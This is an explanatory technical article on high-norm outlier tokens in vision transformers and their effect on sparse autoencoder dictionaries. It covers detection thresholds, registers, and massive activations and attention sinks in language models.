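# How outlier tokens in vision transformers distort feature dictionaries

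## Background: tokens, norms and learned dictionaries

A vision transformer is a neural network that represents an image as a sequence of small square patches, with one vector of numbers for each patch. To find out what such a network represents, researchers often learn a dictionary of *features* from these vectors. Each feature has a direction in the vector space. The aim is for a few directions, added in the right amounts, to rebuild any given vector, and for each direction to stand for something a person can recognise, such as fur or the rim of a wheel. Researchers usually learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that interpretability researchers first established on language models.

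Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that in many large vision transformers, a few patches, usually in plain background, end up with vectors many times as long as the rest. Language models have a related phenomenon called massive activations, in which single coordinates reach extreme values at the first token and at some delimiters. A single dictionary learned from all of a vision transformer's tokens partly describes which tokens have long vectors and what type they are, instead of what is in the image.

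### From image to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture built for text, to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into squares of $P \times P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, or 196 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels and patches 16 pixels wide. It flattens each patch's pixel values into a list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of width $d$ (768 in the smallest model, 1,280 in the largest). It then adds a learned position embedding to each vector to record where the patch was in the image. A *token* is one position in the resulting sequence, together with the vector that the model keeps there.

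Some tokens in a vision transformer are not patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues add a learned vector called the CLS token (short for "classification") to the front of the sequence, with the same starting value for every image. Its final vector represents the whole image and is the classifier's only input. Some later models also have *register tokens*, which Darcet and colleagues brought to vision transformers. These are extra learned vectors, added right after the patch embedding, that contain no part of the image and give the model room for internal computation. The model discards them at the output, but they are still present in the middle layers, so anyone who collects activations there has to decide whether to include them in the training data.

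The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes every token's vector in two steps:

$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')).$$

Attn is attention, the only step that moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are three different linear projections of the token's vector. It takes the dot product of one token's query with the keys of all tokens, uses the softmax function to turn the results into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values for that token. MLP is a small feed-forward network, two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them, applied to each token separately. LN is layer normalization.

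In both steps the model adds to the old vector rather than replacing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) unrolls the recursion and shows that a token's vector at any layer equals its starting embedding plus everything that attention and the feed-forward networks have added since. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. This matters for outliers because if an early layer pushes a coordinate to a huge value, the value stays until a later layer adds roughly its opposite.

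### Direction and length

The *norm* of a token is the Euclidean length of its vector. Layer normalization nearly removes it. For each token separately, the operation subtracts the average of the token's $d$ coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and a learned offset to each coordinate. Many language models use a simpler version, which Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, write as

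$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert} \odot g,$$

where $g$ is the vector of gains and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If $x$ becomes ten times as long, so does $\lVert x\rVert$, and the output stays the same. Layer normalization has the same property, since the average and the standard deviation scale along with the vector. So the input to each attention or feed-forward step depends on the direction of a token's vector and hardly at all on its length.

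The normalized copy goes only into that step. The residual stream carries the original vector forward at full length, and an autoencoder attached there receives that original. Two tokens that are nearly identical after normalization can therefore be very different inputs to the autoencoder. Naihin and Stambler start from this mismatch in their work on language models, but their argument rests on the position of the normalization, which is the same in standard vision transformers.

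A vector's length has hardly any effect within one step, but it does have an effect over many layers, because each step adds an update to the vector. An update that turns a short vector to a new direction will barely turn a long one.

The effect of RMSNorm also depends on whether all of a vector's coordinates are large or only one is. If a vector has 768 coordinates, all of size 1, its norm is about 28, and RMSNorm (with gains of 1) leaves every coordinate at 1. If one coordinate is raised to 100, the norm rises to about 104, and RMSNorm shrinks the other 767 coordinates to about 0.27. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that language models use this effect, which they call outlier-driven rescaling.

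### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. The bet behind it is that a transformer encodes many more concepts than its vectors have coordinates, each as a direction, with only a few present in any one token. In the baseline form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, set out for language models, the equations are

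$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}},$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

Here $x$ is the activation of one token. The encoder subtracts a bias vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ from $x$, takes the dot product of the result with each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and adds a second bias to get one score per feature. The ReLU function sets negative scores to zero, which gives the feature strengths $z$. The decoder multiplies each feature's strength by its direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, then sums these vectors and adds $b_{\text{pre}}$ back. So $b_{\text{pre}}$ serves as an origin, and the dictionary only needs to represent how a token differs from it.

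The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all strengths times a coefficient $\lambda$. The penalty favours using few features, which conflicts with reconstructing the input accurately. It only approximates a count of the active features, and it shrinks every strength towards zero, including those of features that are plainly present. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) also points out that training could keep lowering the penalty indefinitely by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the decoder's directions, without changing the reconstruction. Common recipes therefore fix each decoder direction at length 1.

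TopK removes the penalty. The autoencoder keeps the $k$ highest scores for each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the squared error alone. Every token then gets the same number of features, although a patch showing a crowded street may need more than a patch of clear sky. BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced on language models, instead keeps the $n \times k$ highest scores across a batch of $n$ tokens, so the average stays at $k$ but the number can vary from token to token. With 4,096 tokens and $k = 32$, it keeps 131,072 scores, and one token may get 80 of them while another gets one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so that a token's features no longer depend on the other tokens in its batch. The threshold is the lowest positive score kept in a batch, averaged over a number of batches.

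A token's norm affects these rules through its scores. Ignoring biases, the dot product of an encoder row $w_i$ with $x$ is $\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert \cos(w_i, x)$, so multiplying a token's norm by ten multiplies its scores in the shared ranking by ten. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling every activation to norm 1 before passing it to the autoencoder, whereas Naihin and Stambler keep activations at their original norm.

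A *dead feature* is a dictionary entry that fires on no input. It receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so ordinary training cannot repair it, and it takes up a place that another feature could use. Gao and colleagues use a practical cutoff, counting a feature as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens.

The standard measure of reconstruction is the *fraction of variance explained*,

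$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu\rVert^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1. An autoencoder that always returned the mean would have an FVE of 0, and a worse one has a negative value.

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier or regressor trained on frozen activations, for example to predict a patch's position in the image from its token. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form that a linear map can extract, but the model may not use it.

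### One pool, several kinds of token

The loss above is for one token, and training minimises its average over many. Barez and colleagues write that average as an expectation over a single distribution of activations. In practice, the distribution is a pool of token vectors collected from one layer by running the model on a large set of images. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) trains BatchTopK autoencoders on CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions, using four randomly chosen patch tokens from each image. This sampling leaves out the CLS token and includes outlier patches at whatever rate they occur.

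No term in the equations depends on a token's type. They use a single origin $b_{\text{pre}}$, sparsity budget and set of directions for all tokens, and squared error on a stretch of blank wall counts as much as the same error on a face. *Priors in Time* (2025) points out, for language models, that the BatchTopK objective, when read as a probabilistic model, treats the feature strengths of different tokens as independent draws from the same distribution. Each token has its own multiplier for the sparsity constraint under TopK, while all tokens in the batch share one under BatchTopK.

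So the working assumption is that all tokens in the pool come from one kind of distribution. The alternative is a mixture, $p(x) = \sum_t \pi_t\, p_t(x)$, in which $t$ runs over ordinary patches, outlier patches, CLS tokens and registers, and $\pi_t$ is the share of each type. The average loss then splits up in the same way:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_t \pi_t\, \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[\mathcal{L}].$$

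A token type's influence on the dictionary depends on both its share of the tokens and the size of its reconstruction errors, so a rare type can have a large influence. The mean of a mixture of types also need not be close to the typical tokens of any one type.

Pooling token types can still be reasonable. If the types differ little, pooling provides more data and does no harm. Even if they differ more, a shared dictionary lets a researcher check whether the same feature fires on a patch and on the CLS token, which is awkward with two separate dictionaries.

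### Outlier tokens and outlier dimensions

"Outlier" has two meanings in the literature. If the pool is laid out as a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, an *outlier token* is a row whose norm is far above that of most rows in the same layer. Ro and colleagues define it by a cutoff: patch token $v$ is an outlier if $\lVert v\rVert_2 > \tau$, with $\tau$ set separately for different models. The excess may be spread over the whole row or concentrated in a few entries. An *outlier dimension* is a column. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) defines it as a coordinate whose mean is large relative to its variation from token to token, so that it adds nearly the same offset to every input.

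Outlier tokens and outlier coordinates both occur in vision and language models. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) treats them as separate problems in a single vision transformer. It adds four register tokens to deal with high-norm patches, and uses other methods for a small set of coordinates that are large on every patch of every image. Qiu and colleagues call such coordinates in language models "residual sinks".

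The vector of 768 coordinates from above shows why the two do different damage. Suppose that ordinary tokens have norms of about 28, and that one coordinate then takes the value 100 on all of them. Every norm rises to about 104, so no token stands out in a histogram of norms. But all tokens now point in nearly the same direction, whatever the images show. If the other coordinates are unrelated, the cosine similarity between any two tokens is about 0.93. Each feature's score also shifts by a constant, the dot product of its encoder row with the mean. Subtracting the mean from every token removes both effects completely. Rescaling each token to length 1 does not, because it leaves the tokens' directions unchanged.

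Suppose instead that one token in a hundred has a norm of 280. The mean moves by less than 3, even if all the long tokens point the same way, and subtracting it barely changes their length. The harm comes from their size, which affects both the squared error and the ranking of scores. Rescaling removes this harm, but the outlier tokens may still differ from ordinary ones in direction.

A layer can have both problems at once, even in the same coordinate. Qiu and colleagues describe one coordinate in the language model Qwen3-235B-A22B that is large on most tokens and extreme on the first token. Diagnosing a layer therefore requires checking both the spread of norms across tokens and the mean of each coordinate relative to its standard deviation.

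## Identifying outlier tokens in a vision transformer

Outlier tokens enter the model as ordinary patch tokens, so the only way to find them is to look at the activations. Computer vision researchers found them in 2023 while investigating why a new model did badly at a task its predecessor had done well.

### The discovery in DINOv2

DINO is a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. Its attention maps, which record how much attention the CLS token gives to each patch, tend to follow the outlines of objects. An algorithm called LOST uses this property to locate objects without labelled examples. Darcet and colleagues got disappointing results when they ran LOST on DINO's successor, DINOv2, even though DINOv2's features work well for segmentation and depth estimation. DINOv2's attention maps, unlike DINO's, had isolated bright spots, mostly in the background. The maps of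 DeiT-III, which learns from class labels, and OpenCLIP, which learns from captions, had them too.

Darcet and colleagues then found that the norms of the output tokens separate the bright spots from other patches. They compared a DINO model with DINOv2 ViT-g/14 ("g" stands for giant, and 14 is the patch width in pixels). The DINO model had no extreme norms. In DINOv2, most patch tokens had norms between 0 and 100, and a few had norms roughly ten times as high as the rest. A histogram over a small set of images had two peaks, so they set a cutoff between them, at 150, and found 2.37% of tokens above it. That is about six of the 256 patches in a 224 × 224 pixel image. They chose the cutoff by hand and warned that it can vary across models.

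In the 40-layer DINOv2 model, high-norm tokens became distinct from the rest around layer 15, and they appeared only after about a third of training. Of six model sizes from Tiny to giant, only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) had them. Size does not fully explain the outliers, though, because OpenCLIP and DeiT-III had them at size Base as well as Large. Darcet and colleagues said they could not fully determine which aspects of training were responsible.

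The outliers also occur on patches that are very similar to their neighbours, such as patches of sky or blank wall. Darcet and colleagues found this by measuring the cosine similarity between each patch and its four neighbours right after the patch embedding, before attention mixes information between tokens. They suggest that the model learns to recognise patches that add little and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image, which fits what linear probes can read from those tokens.

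The outliers are more common near the border of the image, where photographs usually show background, and at some positions more than 20% of tokens exceed the cutoff. In the official DINOv2 model, a map of outlier positions also has vertical stripes. Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to the original training code, which shrinks the grid of position embeddings without antialiasing. When they trained models with antialiasing, the stripes disappeared, but outliers were still more common near the border. So a strange spatial pattern in a map of outliers may come from an implementation detail rather than image content.

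### The reassessment of 2026

Much of this account is based on one model, DINOv2 ViT-g. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) tested it on publicly released DINO, DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP models of several sizes. They also tested two hierarchical families: PVTv2, which merges patches into coarser grids as depth increases, and Swinv2, which restricts attention to local windows. They ran 5,000 ImageNet validation images through each model and plotted the norms of the output tokens before the final layer normalization.

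The norm distributions differ in shape as well as scale. OpenCLIP-B has two clear peaks, a large one at low norms and a small one at high norms, and the high-norm tokens form saturated spots on the image's norm map. DeiT3-S has one skewed peak, with most norms between 200 and 900 and a long tail from 900 to 1,400. Its norm maps look noisy, with high values scattered across the image. DINOv2-B has one narrow, symmetric peak with almost no tail, and its maps are clean. Every PVTv2 model except the smallest has two peaks.

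Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that the largest versions of DINOv2, DeiT3 and OpenCLIP have outliers, but found them in small models too. OpenCLIP-B has at least as many as the larger OpenCLIP-H, and its norms are considerably higher. Darcet and colleagues had already reported outliers in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III at size Base, which has about 86 million parameters. This makes the finding a smaller correction than Baxevanakis and colleagues suggest to the claim that outliers emerge in models with more than 300 million parameters. Darcet and colleagues based that limit on DINOv2 alone, and it roughly holds there, since the reassessment also found no outliers in the small and base versions of DINOv2. The new evidence comes from still smaller models, such as PVT-b2, which has 25 million parameters and two peaks in its norm distribution.

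High-norm patches resembled their neighbours more than other patches did in the ordinary vision transformers DINOv2-G, DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B. This pattern was mostly absent in the hierarchical models. In Swin-S, where high norms cluster on semantically related patches, the difference between high-norm and other patches was slight. In PVT-b2, neither kind of patch resembled its neighbours. A high norm in a hierarchical model is therefore poor evidence that the patch shows empty background.

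Baxevanakis and colleagues also object that Darcet and colleagues used "artifact", "outlier" and "high-norm token" interchangeably. This causes no problem in DINOv2-G, where the attention map and the map of norms nearly coincide. But in DINOv2-L, Baxevanakis and colleagues found a patch that dominates the attention map and has no matching peak in the map of output norms. They conclude that such a patch is a high-attention token but not a high-norm one.

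A drop in patch norms in the last layer may be a simpler explanation for the mismatch that Baxevanakis and colleagues describe in DINOv2-L. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) tracks the largest patch norm through the same architecture, averaged over 1,000 images. This norm jumps at layer 17 and drops so much in the last layer that the researchers had trouble telling outliers from normal patches there, so they identify outliers one layer earlier. The last layer computes its attention from the tokens that enter it, whereas the map of output norms uses the tokens that leave it. A patch with a huge norm on entry and a moderate one on exit would therefore produce the mismatch. Comparing the high-attention patches from Baxevanakis and colleagues with norms from the second-to-last layer would test this.

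### Background patches with ordinary norms

Even a correct list of high-norm tokens may leave out patches that behave like outliers in other ways. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) scored each patch by the cosine similarity between its token and the CLS token, which ignores the tokens' norms. The highest-scoring patch in an image fell inside the annotated box around the object 42.7% of the time for a vision transformer trained on class labels, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet, a convolutional network.

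DINO has no high-norm tokens, but it scored only slightly higher, at 45.3%, while a ResNet trained with the DINO method scored 71.1%. Adding registers to the label-trained transformer removed its high norms but left its score at 41.5%. So the patch most similar to the summary of the whole image is often a background patch, whether or not the model has high-norm tokens. Shi and colleagues conclude that high norms are a late symptom of a more general tendency to store image-level information in the background.

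The score depends on a single patch per image, and similarity to the CLS token does not prove that the patch has lost its local content. Still, a dictionary trained on DINO could contain features that describe the whole image and fire on empty background. A histogram of norms would not reveal these features, and filtering by norm removes only the problems caused by the norms themselves.

### Collecting and plotting the norms

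The measurements should use the dictionary's input activations, which usually come from the residual stream at one layer, before any layer normalization. The norms of queries, keys and values can't replace these measurements. In OpenCLIP-B, Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the tokens with high norms at the output have unusually low query, key and value norms. In DINOv2-S, some tokens have high key norms, but most of those tokens have typical norms at the output.

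Outliers appear at different depths in different models, so every layer is worth measuring. Jiang and colleagues found that they start at layer 6 in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and at layer 17 in DINOv2-L, right after the feed-forward step, where a small set of neurons produces them. In *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues report that in the base model of SigLIP2, which learns from captions like OpenCLIP, the pattern is strongest in the second-to-last layer and milder at the output. In transformers that generate images by diffusion, they found the outliers mainly in intermediate layers. The middle layers may therefore contain outliers even when the histogram at the output is clean. Conversely, a dictionary for layer 3 of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 probably needs no correction for outlier patches, however many the final layer has.

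Patch tokens, the CLS token and registers each need their own histogram of norms. In a DINOv2 model with four registers, Darcet and colleagues found that only the registers have high norms. With 256 patches, four registers and one CLS token, the registers make up 1.5% of the sequence. A histogram of all tokens could therefore have a small second peak much like the one in the original DINOv2, even though no patch is an outlier.

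Both axes of the histogram should be logarithmic. If outliers are 2% of the tokens and their norms are widely spread, the second peak may be hundreds of times lower than the first and invisible on a linear vertical axis. On a logarithmic horizontal axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so layers with typical norms of 50 and 500 fit on the same plot, and a tenfold excess looks the same in both. Detecting rare outliers also requires many images. At 256 patches per image, 5,000 images give 1.28 million norms, so even a group that makes up 0.1% of tokens has about 1,280 members.

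An outlier dimension can hide outlier tokens in such a plot. Siméoni and colleagues found that in their DINOv3 model with 7 billion parameters, the oversized coordinates grow with depth and are largest at the output. Suppose that ordinary tokens have norms of 50 and outliers have norms of 500, and that another coordinate then takes the value 600 on every token. The norms become

$$\sqrt{50^2 + 600^2} \approx 602 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{500^2 + 600^2} \approx 781.$$

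The ratio between the norms of outlier and ordinary tokens falls from 10 to 1.3. Subtracting the mean activation before computing the norms restores most of the original ratio. Plotting the norms with and without this subtraction takes almost no extra compute and shows whether the mean is hiding outliers in that layer.

The next step is to plot the norms on the original images. In ordinary vision transformers, outliers should appear as isolated patches in uniform areas. High norms that follow an object's outline, or cluster on meaningful regions as they do in Swin, suggest a different phenomenon, and removing those tokens would remove image content. Two more checks are easy to run on the whole sample. The first is to compare outliers with their neighbouring patches, as Darcet and colleagues did. The second is to map how often each grid position has a high norm, which would reveal a preference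 for the border or a stripe pattern like the one in DINOv2.

### Setting a threshold

Researchers have used several rules to decide which tokens are outliers. Darcet and colleagues used a fixed cutoff, placed in the gap between two peaks in the distribution of token norms. Jiang and colleagues also used fixed cutoffs, 150 for DINOv2-L and 75 for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, and Ro and colleagues used one for CLIP. Baxevanakis and colleagues took the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model. Wu and colleagues counted a token as an outlier if its norm was more than twice the median.

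The percentile rule has a flaw that follows from its definition. The 98th percentile is the value that 2% of tokens exceed, so the rule labels 2% of tokens as outliers in every model. Take a layer with 10,000 patch tokens whose norms follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2. This layer has no outliers in any useful sense. The 98th percentile of a normal distribution lies 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a threshold of

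$$50 + 2.05 \times 2 = 54.1,$$

and about 200 tokens exceed it. Their average norm is 54.8, less than 10% above the average of the whole layer. The outliers in DINOv2 ViT-g exceed ordinary tokens by a factor of about ten.

The table shows how many tokens each rule would label in this layer and in four variations of it. All the layers are invented, and each has 10,000 tokens. Any outliers have norms near 500 before any rescaling. The extra coordinate in the last row is separate from the coordinates that give the outliers their large norms.

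| Layer | Fixed cutoff of 150 | Gap between peaks | Top 2% | Twice the median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No outliers | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 237 outliers | 237 | 237 | 200 | 237 |
| 10 outliers | 10 | 10 | 200 | 10 |
| 237 outliers, all norms four times as large | 10,000 | 237 | 200 | 237 |
| 237 outliers, one extra coordinate of 600 on every token | 10,000 | 237 | 200 | 0 |

The percentile rule labels 200 tokens as outliers. With 237 outliers, the same share as in DINOv2 ViT-g, it leaves 37 of them in the training data. With only 10 outliers, 190 of the tokens it labels are ordinary. An outlier share this low is realistic, since a cutoff of 100 excluded only 0.1% of SigLIP2-B's tokens when Wu and colleagues applied it.

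A fixed cutoff fails on a model whose norms have a different scale. Most norms in DeiT3-S lie between 200 and 900, so the cutoff of 150 from DINOv2 would label practically every token an outlier. The cutoff of 75 from OpenCLIP would mislabel some ordinary tokens in DINOv2, where norms up to 100 are common. The scale can also change within one architecture. When Siméoni and colleagues trained a version of their 7-billion-parameter model with a learned bias on the output of attention, its patch norms were generally higher, with no clear outliers.

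*SinkPruner* (2026), which describes a method for discarding image tokens before a language model processes them, prefers ranking because ranking tokens within each encoder adapts to a new range of norms, whereas an absolute threshold requires examining the norm distribution of every new encoder. Ranking is reasonable for pruning, since the purpose is to shorten the input and a few ordinary tokens more or less will seldom matter. But someone building a dictionary has to examine one model closely anyway, and needs to know whether it has outliers at all.

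A threshold of twice the median norm adapts to the scale of each layer and can find zero outliers, so it is a good default for comparing many layers automatically, which is how Wu and colleagues use it. However, the factor of two is arbitrary. When the norms have a long tail and no second peak, as in DeiT3-S, the threshold divides the tail at a point where the distribution has no break. It also misses outliers when a large coordinate shared by all tokens inflates every norm, as in the last row of the table, unless one subtracts the mean first.

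The gap between peaks is the only one of these rules that checks whether there is a separate group of tokens before labeling any. It doesn't work without a gap, and there may be more than one. When Wu and colleagues plotted the norms of SigLIP2-So400, a larger SigLIP2 model, on 10,000 images, the outliers formed two separate groups, and a first attempt to remove them took out only the more conspicuous one. A threshold in the upper gap would also miss the other group, so the threshold should go in the lowest gap above the main peak, provided that the tokens just above that gap also look like outliers on the images.

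One can test a threshold by raising or lowering it by 20%. If the number of labelled tokens hardly changes, the threshold lies in a real gap. In the invented layer with 237 outliers, every threshold from 60 to 400 labels nearly the same number of tokens. If the number changes steadily, the outliers are the tail of the distribution instead of a separate group, and any cutoff is chosen for convenience. It is then better to divide the tokens into several bands by norm and report reconstruction error or feature use for each band.

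### Percentile cuts in studies of small models

The choice of rule matters most for small models, which may not have outliers at all. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that DINOv2-S had clean norm maps and chose it as a contrast case without outliers, but they applied the same 2% rule to it as to the other models. The patches it labelled as outliers were less similar to their neighbours than ordinary patches were, the reverse of the pattern in DINOv2-G. The rule selects redundant background in DINOv2-G but seems to select patches with distinctive content in DINOv2-S, and dropping the top 2% before training a dictionary on the small model would lose those patches.

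Comparing "outlier" patches with the rest can also mislead. A linear probe recovered the position of 19% of the "outlier" patches in DINOv2-S and 28% of the others. Baxevanakis and colleagues list this model among the small ones in which outliers contain less local information, although elsewhere they call the differences minor and consistent with a lack of artifacts. Norm can vary with position or texture even among ordinary tokens, so the top 2% may differ from the rest without forming a distinct group. A more informative test is whether the difference grows gradually with the norm or jumps at some value. Baxevanakis and colleagues tested this on PVT-b2 by moving the cutoff from the top 50% of tokens to the top 2%, and the probe's accuracy on position rose as the cutoff became stricter.

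Some small models do have outliers. The best evidence comes from OpenCLIP-B, whose norm distribution has a second peak that does not depend on any choice of percentile. DeiT3-S is harder to classify. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* (Bach, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) reports high-norm tokens in a small DeiT-III model and finds that registers only partly reduce them. The single skewed peak that Baxevanakis and colleagues measured is compatible with that report, since some tokens have norms well above the rest. But because the distribution has no gap, the share of outliers depends on where the researcher sets the cutoff, and a figure of 2% from a 98th-percentile cutoff does not measure how common they are.

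## Massive activations and attention sinks in language models

Language models have outlier tokens too, usually the first token of a text and some of its punctuation. Researchers know much more about how outliers form in language models than in vision transformers, and most studies of dictionary training use language models. How far those studies apply to vision transformers depends on how alike the two kinds of outlier are.

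### Where massive activations occur

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a *massive activation* as a coordinate of a token's vector whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. Later researchers also call it a spike. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, the median magnitude was 0.2 and the largest was 2,622. About four of roughly 40,000 values were massive.

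In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations always appear in coordinates 1415 and 2533. They occur on the first token and on the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only on the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them on other delimiters and on words such as "and" and "of". In LLaMA2-7B they appear suddenly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and shrink in the last two layers.

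The location of massive activations can also depend on whether the text begins with a BOS token, the special token that many models place first. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found that without a BOS token, Mistral-7B has its massive activations on the first period instead of the first token. When a BOS token was added, the massive activations moved to it. It is therefore worth checking this tokenizer setting before collecting activations from a language model.

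Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what these values do by changing them once, at the layer where they first appear, then running the rest of the model as usual. The table shows WikiText perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), and average accuracy on five question-answering tasks.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
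| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero had no effect. So the models need the few massive activations, but these don't need to vary with the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that they act as fixed biases.

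The bias works through attention. In the layers after massive activations appear, most attention goes to the tokens that have them. Such a token is called an *attention sink* because it receives a large share of attention whatever its content. Attention weights always sum to one, so a head must place weight somewhere even when no token holds useful information. In LLaMA2-7B, the sinks contribute nearly the same vector to every later token, and this vector changes little from one text to another, so attending to a sink amounts to adding a constant.

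### How a massive activation becomes a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process through models of the Llama and Qwen families. It starts in an early feed-forward step, which in these models multiplies two linear projections of its normalized input $h$:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big).$$

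SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If SiLU changes its input little, each output coordinate $k$ is approximately a quadratic function of $h$. For the coordinates with massive activations, this function simplifies further:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h)_k \approx h^\top S_k h \approx \lambda_k (s^\top h)^2 .$$

The weights determine the matrix $S_k$, which has one eigenvalue, $\lambda_k$, far larger than the others. The corresponding unit eigenvector is $s$. A token that lies along $s$ gets a huge output, and doubling its component along $s$ quadruples that output. In Llama 2 7B, $s$ is nearly the same for all the massive coordinates, so they spike together in fixed proportions.

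The first token reaches this direction because the causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns it towards $s$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary item in first position in seven models, and over 98% of the items produced massive activations in every model. Periods and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so attention turns them towards $s$ in much the same way.

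The residual stream then carries the massive values through the middle layers, which add contributions a hundred to a thousand times smaller. A late layer adds roughly the opposite values, which brings the token back to a normal size.

Before each attention step, normalization scales the whole vector, including its massive coordinates, down to a standard length. Sun, Chen and colleagues reported that the four largest magnitudes in LLaMA2-7B are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The ratio is 1.69 within the first pair and 1.68 within the second, as one would expect if each pair belongs to one token. Those tokens would have norms of about 3,044 and 933. RMSNorm with gains of 1 would turn the massive coordinates into 55.1 and 32.5 for the first token and 55.0 and 32.7 for the second, removing the threefold difference in length.

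The other 4,094 coordinates, already small, shrink to almost zero. In the longer token, a coordinate of 0.2 becomes 0.004, about a hundredth of what it would become in an ordinary token with a norm of 30. So the input to attention is a sparse vector that is almost the same for every token with massive activations, whatever word it stands for.

The key of such a token is a linear projection of this sparse vector, so it is nearly constant too. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these keys usually span only one or two dimensions. A head has a sink when the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to these keys than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. In the remaining heads, attention depends on content.

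### Disagreements about the cause

Several papers from 2026 agree that an early feed-forward step produces the massive activations, but they disagree about the trigger. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the assumption that SiLU changes its input little. It compares the input and output of SiLU on the first token in six models. If SiLU left its input unchanged, the cosine similarity and the ratio of norms would both be 1. LLaMA-2-7B came close, with 0.97 and 0.81, but QwQ-32B had 0.30 and 0.12. The paper concludes that the assumption approximately holds for only one of the six.

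A less strict standard could raise the count from one to two, since DeepSeek-R1-8B, at 0.92 and 0.77, is not far behind LLaMA-2-7B. The two Qwen-based models clearly fail. Sun, Canziani and colleagues presented their detailed evidence for LLaMA-2-7B and noted that other models differ in the details.

Mao and colleagues propose a different trigger, a single coordinate of the input to the feed-forward step, which is coordinate 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one example, its value on the first token was 8.8, while all other coordinates of that token were below 2 in magnitude. They prove that as one input coordinate $x$ grows, the output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector. The growth is quadratic, as in the earlier account, but here SiLU switches off some of the intermediate units instead of passing everything through.

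They then overwrote coordinate 894 on the first token and measured the average share of attention that this token received in the next layer. When they set the coordinate to −7.5 or lower, the share fell from 0.89 to about 0.46 and the massive activations disappeared. A low enough value can therefore switch the sink off, but the experiment doesn't show that the sink needs a high value. The share stayed near 0.89 for every setting down to −2.5, which includes the range of the ordinary tokens in their example (−0.8 to 1.0). Part of the remaining 0.46 arises because early tokens have few others to attend to. In a ten-token sentence, uniform attention would give the first token an average share of 0.29.

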